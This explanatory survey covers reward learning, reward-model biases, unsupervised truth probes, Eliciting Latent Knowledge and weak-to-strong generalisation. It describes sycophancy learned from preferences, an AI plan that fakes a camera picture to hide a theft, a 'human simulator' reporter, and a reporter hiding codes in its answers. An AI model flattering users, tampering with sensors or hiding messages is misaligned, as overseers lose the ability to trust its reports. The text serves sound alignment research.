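The best plan stays the same under the new reward, even though that reward seems to favour A. A robot that moves from B to A and stays there earns 9 and then loses 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, for a total of zero, whereas staying in B earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Over a whole plan, all the potentials cancel except the first, so every plan that starts in A loses 10 and every plan that starts in B keeps its original total.

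Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this works for any potential, and that any other addition may change the best behaviour unless we know more about the environment. For example, if we add a bonus of 2 for moving from A to B but no penalty for going back, the robot does best by moving back and forth between the rooms forever.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

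Comparing a pair of one-step clips would distinguish the two rewards in the table. Staying in B earns more than moving to A under the original reward (1 against 0) but less under the new one (1 against 9). Whether shaping goes undetected therefore depends on what people compare.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward cannot be detected from each kind of feedback, even with an unlimited amount of it. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. A complete run begins in one of the robot's starting states.

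| Feedback | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for steps the robot can never reach |
| Choices between gambles on complete runs | The same changes, and positive rescaling |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | Positive rescaling, rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments much more |
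| The best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about a person's preferences than error-free ones. Suppose three clips are worth 0, 1 and 10 to one person, and 0, 9 and 10 to another. If neither makes mistakes, both rank the clips in the same order. But they would choose differently between the middle clip and a coin toss for the other two. The toss is worth 5 on average, so the first person would take it and the second would take the middle clip. Mistakes make it possible to tell them apart, because the first person will often confuse the two worst clips and the second the two best. This method requires many answers about each pair, and mistakes that follow the assumed formula.

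People may judge a clip by more than what happens in it. In Enduro, a racing game, labellers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking a car. This acted as a kind of shaping, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares several models of how people choose, using participants who had first learned the true reward.

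Some changes to a reward function don't affect behaviour in one environment but do in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, and the true rewards are 4 for X and 0 for Y. A reward of −100 for X and 104 for Y has the same average, 2, so it leads to the same behaviour. If X becomes nine times as likely as Y, the true average rises to 3.6 and the wrong one falls to −79.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned only from behaviour in one environment can be wrong by any amount wherever the probabilities change. They also prove that combining two kinds of feedback reduces the ambiguity if each provides information that the other doesn't.

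### Watching behaviour in chosen environments

Instead of asking for comparisons, a learner can infer the reward by watching someone act, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Many rewards usually fit the behavior seen in a single environment. For example, if someone always takes the shortest path to x and that path passes through y, y may be part of the goal or just on the way.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. They assume that the reward depends only on the state, and that the agent behaves optimally and has the same reward everywhere. If the learner can build any environment from a fixed set of states and see what the agent would do in each of them, it can find the reward up to a positive rescaling and an added constant. Those two changes never affect behaviour in any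 environment, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless. (A reward that is the same in every state is an exception, because it fits all behaviour.)

The learner first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once, and keeps the winners until it has found the best state. It finds the worst state in a similar way. For every other state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when α is 0.3, the state's value is 70% of the way from the worst state's value to the best state's. The learner finds the α at which the agent is indifferent by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, for all the states at once.

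For d states and a precision of ε, the number of environments grows in proportion to log(d/ε). With 1,024 states, 10 environments are enough to find the best state, 10 more to find the worst, and 7 more to place every other state to within a hundredth of the range. But those 27 environments involve about 9,000 separate judgements, each a choice between two options.

The researchers also tried a more realistic version, in which the learner could only move walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's reward averaged more than 5, even for the best of many attempts. After 25 mazes chosen to rule out as many rewards as possible, that error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the approach to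 predicting what a person would want in new tasks.

### A goal pursued well or its opposite pursued badly

People make mistakes, often systematic ones. If a learner has to infer both how rational someone is and what they want, choosing more environments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing.

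They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. If the person's behaviour is π, any pair with p(R) = π explains it perfectly. Every reward belongs to at least one such pair, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce π.

Now define the opposite planner, −p, which treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign: (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

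(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

A chess player who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and is correspondingly bad at losing.

We can't tell a goal from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The opposite pair needs only two extra minus signs, so its program is hardly longer.

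It may even favour absurd explanations. Since applying p to R gives π, no pair can have a much shorter program than π itself. But a program for π needs only a few more lines to become a program for one of these pairs:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
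- the opposites of the planner and reward in the second pair.

These pairs are therefore among the simplest possible. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects the price someone will pay for chocolate. The researchers argue for this but don't prove it. Their proofs exclude contrived programming languages. If a language used a single symbol for the true explanation, that explanation would be the simplest, but only because the language's designer already knew it.

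Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each absurd pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude these pairs, but not others that divide the complexity more evenly. Counting the program's running time as well as its length leaves the problem largely unchanged.

An assumption about the labeller's rationality can let us infer the goal from the answers. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people usually choose the better clip. Without that assumption, the 900 answers about backflips would be equally consistent with a labeller who hated backflips and usually chose the worse clip. Spoken or written statements about what people want have the same problem, because making a statement is also behaviour. Other kinds of feedback help only if we assume something about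 how they relate to the goal.

A learner need not assume that people are perfectly rational or that their mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann find a weaker approach promising, where the learner starts with a model of a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a person's systematic mistakes. Another idea is to treat biases as sensible shortcuts for the environment in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this could be done in practice, and they point out that human goals differ from what evolution selected for.

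They also consider looking inside the person's brain. Suppose Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and think, from her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to please him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Both lines of reasoning lead to the same call, so telling them apart requires knowing which brain activity represents her cards and which represents Bob's confidence, the same problem as in the digit puzzles.

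People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about goals and rationality that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will let a machine infer the rest from data.

### Testing for a goal that is already known

Checking whether an agent has a particular goal can take far fewer questions than discovering its goal. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest test that every agent with a suitable reward passes and every other agent fails. An agent passes if everything it considers optimal is also optimal under the human's reward.

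In one example, an agent has to cross an island to a green square worth 50. Each white square it crosses subtracts 1, and each blue square, which is water, subtracts 50. Two questions about pairs of paths are enough to test the agent. One checks whether it would rather reach the green square than visit more white ones, and the other checks whether it would rather cross white squares than blue ones. An agent that answers both correctly may assign the squares different values from these, but it will take a best path from anywhere on this island.

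The proof assumes the agent is perfectly rational and its reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows, here the three colours. The tester also has to be able to trust the answers. Watching the agent's actions isn't enough for certainty, because it may act differently the next time it is in the same place.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to check an agent, to any chosen precision, for every environment with the same states and reward. Amin and Singh's learner needs more environments as the number of states grows. The tester has an advantage like a teacher's over a learner, but it must already know the reward, be able to build any environment, and see everything the agent would do there.

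People usually can't write down their own reward, so in a driving simulation the researchers first inferred it from comparisons. With simulated answers, one six-question test classified every agent correctly, but building it took 100 comparisons. In a pilot study with human answers, accuracy was 72%.

### Comparisons for language models

Developers of language models use comparisons in much the same way. People, or other models, choose the better of two answers, and a *reward model* learns to score answers by fitting these choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a question doesn't change the probability of any choice. The scores can therefore rank answers to the same question but have no absolute meaning.

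These reward models usually learn from many more comparisons than the backflip required, since they have to judge conversation, mathematics and code. *RightDiff* (2026) draws on about 109,000 pairs from four public collections. It uses 50,000 for a first stage of training and 5,000 for a second, which is limited to pairs that the model judged correctly in only two to six of eight attempts. Not all the labels are human judgements. One collection pairs working programs with copies that had bugs deliberately added, so the better version was known in advance.

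The benefit of further comparisons falls quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and used a separate "gold" reward as the truth. The best improvement a reward model could produce grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). On such a curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons helps as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

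Choosing comparisons better can reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of 200,000 collected in advance. Their method updates both models as answers arrive and uses the reward model's uncertainty to decide what to ask, much as Christiano and colleagues did. By extrapolation, they expect a million labels to match a billion.

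Labels can also carry more information. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the strength of each preference, and one version matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs. But using people's own ratings of their preferences as "slight" or "clear" brought no significant improvement.

The number of labels needed can be much smaller when other people's answers have already narrowed the possibilities. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learns several basic reward functions from many people, then describes each new user as a weighted mixture of them. The experiments used at most 40 samples per user. A larger set of basic functions allows finer distinctions between users but requires more samples to find the weights.

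### Long answers and flattery

A person's choice between two answers doesn't show why they made it. If people often prefer longer answers for the extra useful detail, "useful" and "long" both fit most of the labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes length and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, as spurious features that reward models pick up from human preferences. Training a language model on the reward can greatly amplify a slight preference for length.

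More comparisons of the same kind would preserve the pattern, as more red squares did at the start. Even carefully constructed collections can contain such patterns. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a set of comparisons for testing reward models, for superficial features that predict the preferred answer. In one part, length and formatting were the main predictors. Length also helped predict the preferred answer in another part, even though its designers had tried to make the labels neutral.

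Reward models can be biased for or against longer answers. The standard reward models tested in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gave markedly lower scores to longer answers to mathematics problems. Subtracting points for length could therefore make some reward models worse.

Length isn't always spurious, either. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which balancing answer lengths made rewards depend less on length but also lowered overall accuracy. On questions where people wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. The paper also warns that correcting for length can push training towards other spurious features, particularly sycophancy and a confident tone.

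Sycophancy is harder to remove, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) lists it among the unsolved problems of reward models. To measure sycophancy separately from ignorance, the researchers kept only questions for which a reward model preferred the correct answer, then added a user's suggestion to see whether the preference changed. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) deliberately induced the problem by adding a flattering phrase to part of a preference dataset. The phrase tended to mislead a standard reward model more as the share of data containing it grew.

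Even written instructions to the labeller may not be enough. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model made the comparisons by following written principles that discouraged sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The reward model scored answers on a list of named behaviours, so the researchers could prevent undesirable ones from raising the score. With that restriction, its scores depended less on users' stated opinions. The correction required no new comparisons, but someone had to know in advance to include sycophancy on the list.

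## Finding the concept of truth inside a language model

People comparing two answers may prefer a false one because it looks right, so a language model trained on their choices can learn to produce convincing falsehoods. Its internal state may still contain the information needed to recognise them as false. Researchers have tried to extract that information without asking people what is true.

When a language model processes a text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that works from a weighted sum of these numbers. If φ(x) is the list of activations for a statement x, the probe calculates

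p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weights θ define a direction in the space of activations, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability that x is true. Researchers usually fit θ and b to statements that people have labelled "true" or "false". *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), a method that needs no such labels. CCS looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers.

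### A direction with two ends

CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). One is true and the other false, but they also differ in their last word. To remove that difference, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then chooses θ and b to minimise the loss over n questions:

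L = (1/n) Σ { [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))² }.

The first term penalises pairs of probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01, compared with 0 + 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.64 + 0.81 for 0.9 and 0.9.

Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). If the probe was consistent, so that p(x⁻) = 1 − p(x⁺), this swaps the two probabilities in each pair. Neither term of the loss depends on their order, so a probe for "true" and a probe for "false" have the same loss, and it takes one more bit to tell them apart.

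Burns and colleagues took that bit from the test data by reporting the accuracy of whichever orientation did better. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any general preference for one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%.

Choosing the probe's orientation is the two-way naming problem that Castelli and Cover studied, so it needs few labels. For a probe that is right 71.2% of the time, a majority vote over 13 randomly chosen labeled examples picks the better orientation about 95% of the time.

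### Supplying the missing bit

In principle, logic can supply the bit without any labels. Burns and colleagues suggest taking two statements that the probe puts at opposite ends. Exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, while "or" makes a true one. The end where the probe puts the "and" statement must then be "false".

This assumes that the probe works on compound statements and that we know which word means "and". If we swap "true" with "false" and "and" with "or" everywhere, all the logical relations still hold. The missing bit therefore comes from people's shared understanding of what "and" means.

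In *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024) supply the bit before the main training. Their probes have several layers and a different loss, but swapping x⁺ and x⁻ still doesn't change the loss, so the orientation depends on the random starting weights. To break this symmetry, they pass short descriptions of the two classes, such as "negative" and "positive", through the language model. They briefly train the probe to output 0 for the first description and 1 for the second, then continue without labels. A person or a language model has to write the two descriptions once for each task.

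The researchers compared symmetry breaking with using true labels to orient the finished probes. With one language model, Mistral-7B, the average F1 score was 92.2 out of 100 with symmetry breaking and 92.3 with true labels. With Llama-3-8B, symmetry breaking averaged 74.2 and true labels 84.5. The largest gap was on a collection of legal questions, where symmetry breaking scored 51.2 and true labels 78.3. Scoville and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry breaking sometimes leaves a probe the wrong way round. The legal tasks also had six labelled examples in each prompt, so only the tests on film and product reviews had none. Too much of the initial training slowly lowered the scores, and the best amount differed between models, so choosing it may require labels too.

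### More than two rivals

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that far more concepts than "true" and "false" have a low loss, so one bit is not enough to pick out the intended one. For any rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to each question, such as "yes if the question has an even number of letters", a probe can give x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 whenever the rule gives "yes", and the reverse whenever it gives "no". The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

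These rules cover every possible set of answers, as in the earlier example of twenty doubtful cases. Because the two texts in each pair must get opposite answers, people need to label only one of them, but this requirement doesn't connect one question to another.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Farquhar and colleagues first corrected a quirk in the loss, whose second term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. With the corrected loss, replacing p by 1 − p for any set of questions leaves the total unchanged. Reversal is therefore a separate symmetry for each question, so without some restriction on the probe, people would have to label every question.

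A linear probe is restricted to one weight per activation, but a layer may have thousands of activations. With 4,096, a probe can typically produce any pattern of "yes" and "no" answers to about 2,000 questions with a loss close to zero. Which of these probes training finds depends on the learner's prior, particularly on which features are most *salient*, meaning that they stand out most in the activations.

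Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding an irrelevant word to the end of film review prompts, "Banana" for a random half and "Shed" for the rest. Both texts in a pair ended with the same word, but the word evidently changed how the language model, Chinchilla-70B, represented the difference between "positive" and "negative". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

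In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. The researchers note that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than her opinion itself. In a model further trained to follow instructions, the probes predicted Alice's opinion only after she repeated it several times.

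CCS probes could also learn Alice's opinion instead of the truth when the prompt didn't state her opinion on the specific text. In a test on the topics of short texts, the prompt explained that Alice disliked capitalism and that she always gave the wrong answer when a text was about a company. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their starting weights, gave her wrong answers about companies and correct answers about everything else, so labels on other topics would not have revealed the problem.

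Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the correct answer. CCS also made much the same predictions as a method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most. In the original experiments by Burns and colleagues, that simpler method was right 70.1% of the time, about one percentage point less than CCS. The accuracy of CCS therefore seems to have come mostly from the prior in favour of salient features.

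*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes *cluster-normalisation* to weaken this prior. The method sorts the pairs of activations into clusters and subtracts the averages within each cluster, so that a feature such as the added word no longer stands out.

Burns has also suggested that if a model contains only a few features that behave like truth, people could list them and identify the right one. Separating a thousand candidates would take at least ten yes-or-no labels, which is still very few. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long, because predicting text from the internet requires representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent, so further consistency rules may not exclude them.

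### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a different criterion. They look for a set of labels in which a pretrained language model can predict each label from all the others. For a set of labelled examples D, their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization*, tries to maximise

U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

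Here P is the probability that the language model assigns to label yᵢ for example xᵢ, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Labeling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem "true", for instance, is a contradiction. Without I(D), the method might give every example the same label, because the labels would then be very easy to predict.

The search usually starts with eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label most likely under the language model, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally if the score falls. Unlike CCS, this method can find the orientation by itself, because the labels are the words "True" and "False" and the model has learned from human text how people use them.

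The researchers then trained language models on the resulting labels. The table compares the accuracy of these models, models trained on supplied labels, and CCS probes. The supplied labels are the correct answers for three of the tasks and crowd workers' judgements for the task of choosing between two replies.

| Task | Mutually predictable labels | Supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
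| Recognise common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Tell which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

On the first three tasks, the method replaced between 2,048 and 2,560 labels. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so the method did much better than the people who would have supplied the labels.

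Wen and colleagues also used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on the labelled pairs and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels when another reward model scored both. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

The method failed on a task that the researchers designed to be impossible. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only the preferred one contained the word "sun". They asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because neither the poems nor the model's pretraining contained any information about this person's taste. The researchers would have to provide that information, either through some labels or with the sentence "I prefer poems about the sun".

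An experiment with deliberate errors suggests why the method works elsewhere. Wen and colleagues randomly changed some of the correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the one their method had produced. Models did worse with the altered labels than with the method's labels. They suspect that the method's labels agree better with the language model's own understanding of the task. This helps only if the model's understanding matches what people mean, which Wen and colleagues say people still need to check.

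### When another concept stands out more

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when the data contain a more salient concept than the one people ask for. They compared CCS and related probes with a less compute-intensive variant of Wen and colleagues' method, in which the language model repeatedly relabels the examples using its own earlier answers. They also tested *easy-to-hard generalisation*, which trains a probe on labelled statements that people can easily check and applies it to harder questions. The easy statements in this test were comparisons of two numbers.

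In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. The researchers added the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is …", completed with the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy as answers shifted towards the professor's stated opinion, which is a form of sycophancy. Unusual punctuation in one of the solutions changed the accuracy of most methods by less than five points, and a different grammatical tense by less than two. The researchers infer that more salient features do more harm.

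They also asked two questions about the same political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. The same happened when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, except with combinations of many probes, built from the main directions of variation in the activations.

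The result was similar for online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except repeated relabelling gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels. Describing the intended concept clearly was not enough to make most of the methods follow it.

None of the number comparisons comes with a professor's opinion, so their labels can't distinguish a probe that follows the professor from one that follows the truth. Canavan and colleagues tried adding these labels to CCS. They also tried combining up to 256 probes, weighted either by their agreement with one another or by their performance on the easy statements. Both methods sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Cluster-normalisation did not appreciably improve results on the problems with a professor's opinion.

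The researchers used the true labels to orient the unsupervised probes, choosing the direction that better separated true from false answers, so a wrong orientation can't explain the probes' failures. They also chose the layer by how well CCS performed on the unmodified mathematics problems. In practice, where nobody has the true labels, these probes could do worse.

Two further tests trained CCS on only correct claims in one case and only incorrect claims in the other. If every claim is correct, each "Yes" text is true and each "No" text is false, so subtracting the averages should remove information about truth along with information about the last word. The same reasoning applies when every claim is incorrect, but CCS got worse only when every claim was correct.

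The other test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would score the opinions near the middle, but the methods scored them about as confidently as the mathematics problems.

### What is true and what a person would believe

In the tests so far, the researchers had the true answers and could see when a probe had found the wrong concept. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where people would not notice this error. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the *predictor*, predicts what the camera will show if a proposed plan is carried out. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. The plans may be too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond while a fake picture covers the camera.

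To predict the fake picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter fit these labels:

- The *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms and reports what is true.
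- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and reports that.

People supply the labels, so each label is the answer a person would give, which may not be the true answer. The simulator, which gives the person's answer, makes no errors on these labels, while the translator, which gives the true answer, makes one error for each situation that people labelled wrongly. The simulator therefore fits the labels better unless people labelled every situation correctly, in which case the two reporters fit equally well.

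More labels of the same kind cannot reverse this. Suppose a learner allows for a 1% chance that any given label is wrong. Each label then leaves the odds between the two reporters unchanged if people are right about the situation, and shifts them by 99 to 1 in favour of the simulator if people are wrong. Random slips are an exception, because the simulator can't predict them either. In the other cases, a targeted label could decide between the candidates, but here the two reporters disagree only where the person gives the wrong label.

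Better evidence rules out some unintended concepts but leaves others. If someone opens the vault, finds a fake diamond and corrects the label, the new label rules out "what a person would believe after seeing the video" but not "what a person would believe after inspecting the vault". Adding cameras has a similar effect, and Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than the AI system can fool.

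Consistency doesn't distinguish the two reporters either, since a person who believes a statement usually disbelieves its negation. The blog post results are more encouraging. Wen and colleagues' method did not reproduce the annotators' mistakes, presumably because it never used their labels. But the researchers could confirm that it avoided those mistakes only because they had a record of who wrote each post.

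### Proposed ways to favour the truth

A suitable prior might separate the translator from the simulator if labels can't. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu developed the problem, offered prizes for training methods that would favour the translator. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and describes a counterexample to each main type of proposal.

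One idea was to require similar answers in similar situations. For example, a thief might put a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. What happens to the diamond hardly changes from one attempt to the next, so the translator's answers hardly change, whereas the simulator's answer suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe" once the screen goes up too fast to see. A penalty for sudden switches would seem to favour the translator, but it requires a way to measure how similar two situations are. The table gives the counterexample to this idea and to five others.

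| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Require similar answers when the predictor's internal state is similar | A tiny change in that state, such as adding "not" to a sentence, may represent a large change in the world |
| Reward answers that vary with facts the camera doesn't show | A simulator can treat the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and describe a random situation that fits the video |
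| Penalise reporters that help another program predict human beliefs | A simulator's workings may be too scrambled for another program to use |
| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | The reporter can hide a code in its wording, or in answers that people can't check |
| Penalise the use of many of the predictor's activations | What a person would believe may depend on fewer activations than what is true |
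| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The compression may itself simulate a person's beliefs |

The center wants a method that works even in the worst case, so it rejects any proposal for which it can describe a plausible failure. These counterexamples therefore don't show that the proposals would fail on a real model. Many of them assume that simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's state. Some need additional pessimistic assumptions, and the center gave prizes to proposals that only such counterexamples could rule out. For the last proposal in the table, it isn't clear that the harmful kind of compression is computationally feasible.

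Christiano and colleagues had hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center later published a paper on a different open problem, formalising the presumption of independence, which it called central to its approach. The *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, still lists the original problem as open.

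## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

In the vault example, people have to judge plans that they may not understand. Burns, a co-author of CCS, and his colleagues at OpenAI looked for a way to study such supervision by experiment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small language model take the place of fallible humans and label data for a much larger one:

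1. They *fine-tuned* the small model, meaning that they trained it further, on correct labels for a task. This made it the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and the large model trained on those labels. This made it the student.
3. For comparison, another copy of the large model trained on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*,

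PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A student that matches the ceiling scores 1. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student scores 0 if it copies its supervisor perfectly, including the mistakes.

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image-recognition network that classified 56.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a network that had learned from pictures without any labels. The student reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on 40,000 of AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so the PGR was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6/18.3, or 41.5%. A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student. A version of DINO that scored lower with correct labels had a PGR of 57.8% but reached only 60.7% accuracy with AlexNet's labels.

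The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. With the weakest supervisor, the median recovery was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a *confidence term*, which rewards the student for keeping its own confident answers even when the labels contradict them. OpenAI put the resulting model's performance somewhere between that of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

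Results were weaker on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap when the supervisors were smallest, but sometimes more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped. Results were worst on reward modelling, where the student predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training them first on the text of the answers, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points.

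### Why a student can be more accurate than its labels

Pretraining may already have made the intended concept easy for the student to express, so the weak labels only have to point to it. A triangle shows how this can remove mistakes. Picture every possible set of answers as a point, with the correct answers at T and the supervisor's at W. Suppose the rules that the student can easily express form a flat surface through T. Training moves the student to S, the point on this surface closest to W. The line from W to S meets the surface at a right angle, so

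WT² = WS² + ST².

If the supervisor's squared error WT² is 25 and its squared disagreement with the student WS² is 16, the student's squared error is 9. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for another measure of error. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree.

Training removes only the mistakes that the student cannot easily express. If W lies on the surface, the student can copy its supervisor exactly and does not improve on it.

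*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the student first gets near the intended concept. In the paper's model, a concept is a direction in a space of d dimensions. A random starting direction has a correlation of only about 1/√d with the intended one. For difficult concepts, a student that starts there learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, if the number of labels grows only in proportion to d. Pretraining helps by finding the direction along which unlabelled data varies most. As with CCS, this direction has two ends, and the weak labels determine which end means "yes".

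Even a small number of poor labels can be enough to choose the correct orientation. Suppose the pretrained direction, when correctly oriented, gives the right answer 90% of the time, the weak labels are right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The direction and the labels then agree on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of examples. A majority vote over 25 weak labels would pick the correct orientation about 95% of the time, compared with 97% for a vote over three correct labels.

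Further weak labels improve the direction itself, but only up to a point. After T labels, Yao and colleagues bound the average squared distance from the intended direction by approximately

rᵀD₀ + (1 − rᵀ)D∞, where D∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ².

Here r is slightly less than 1, and D₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the region where the proof works. The size of each training step depends on δ, G limits the noise in a step, and μ measures how strongly training on correct labels would move the student towards the intended direction. The supervisor's consistent bias is at most φ. As T grows, the first part of the bound approaches zero and D∞ remains. Smaller steps reduce the noise term in D∞, but adding more weak labels does not reduce the term with φ.

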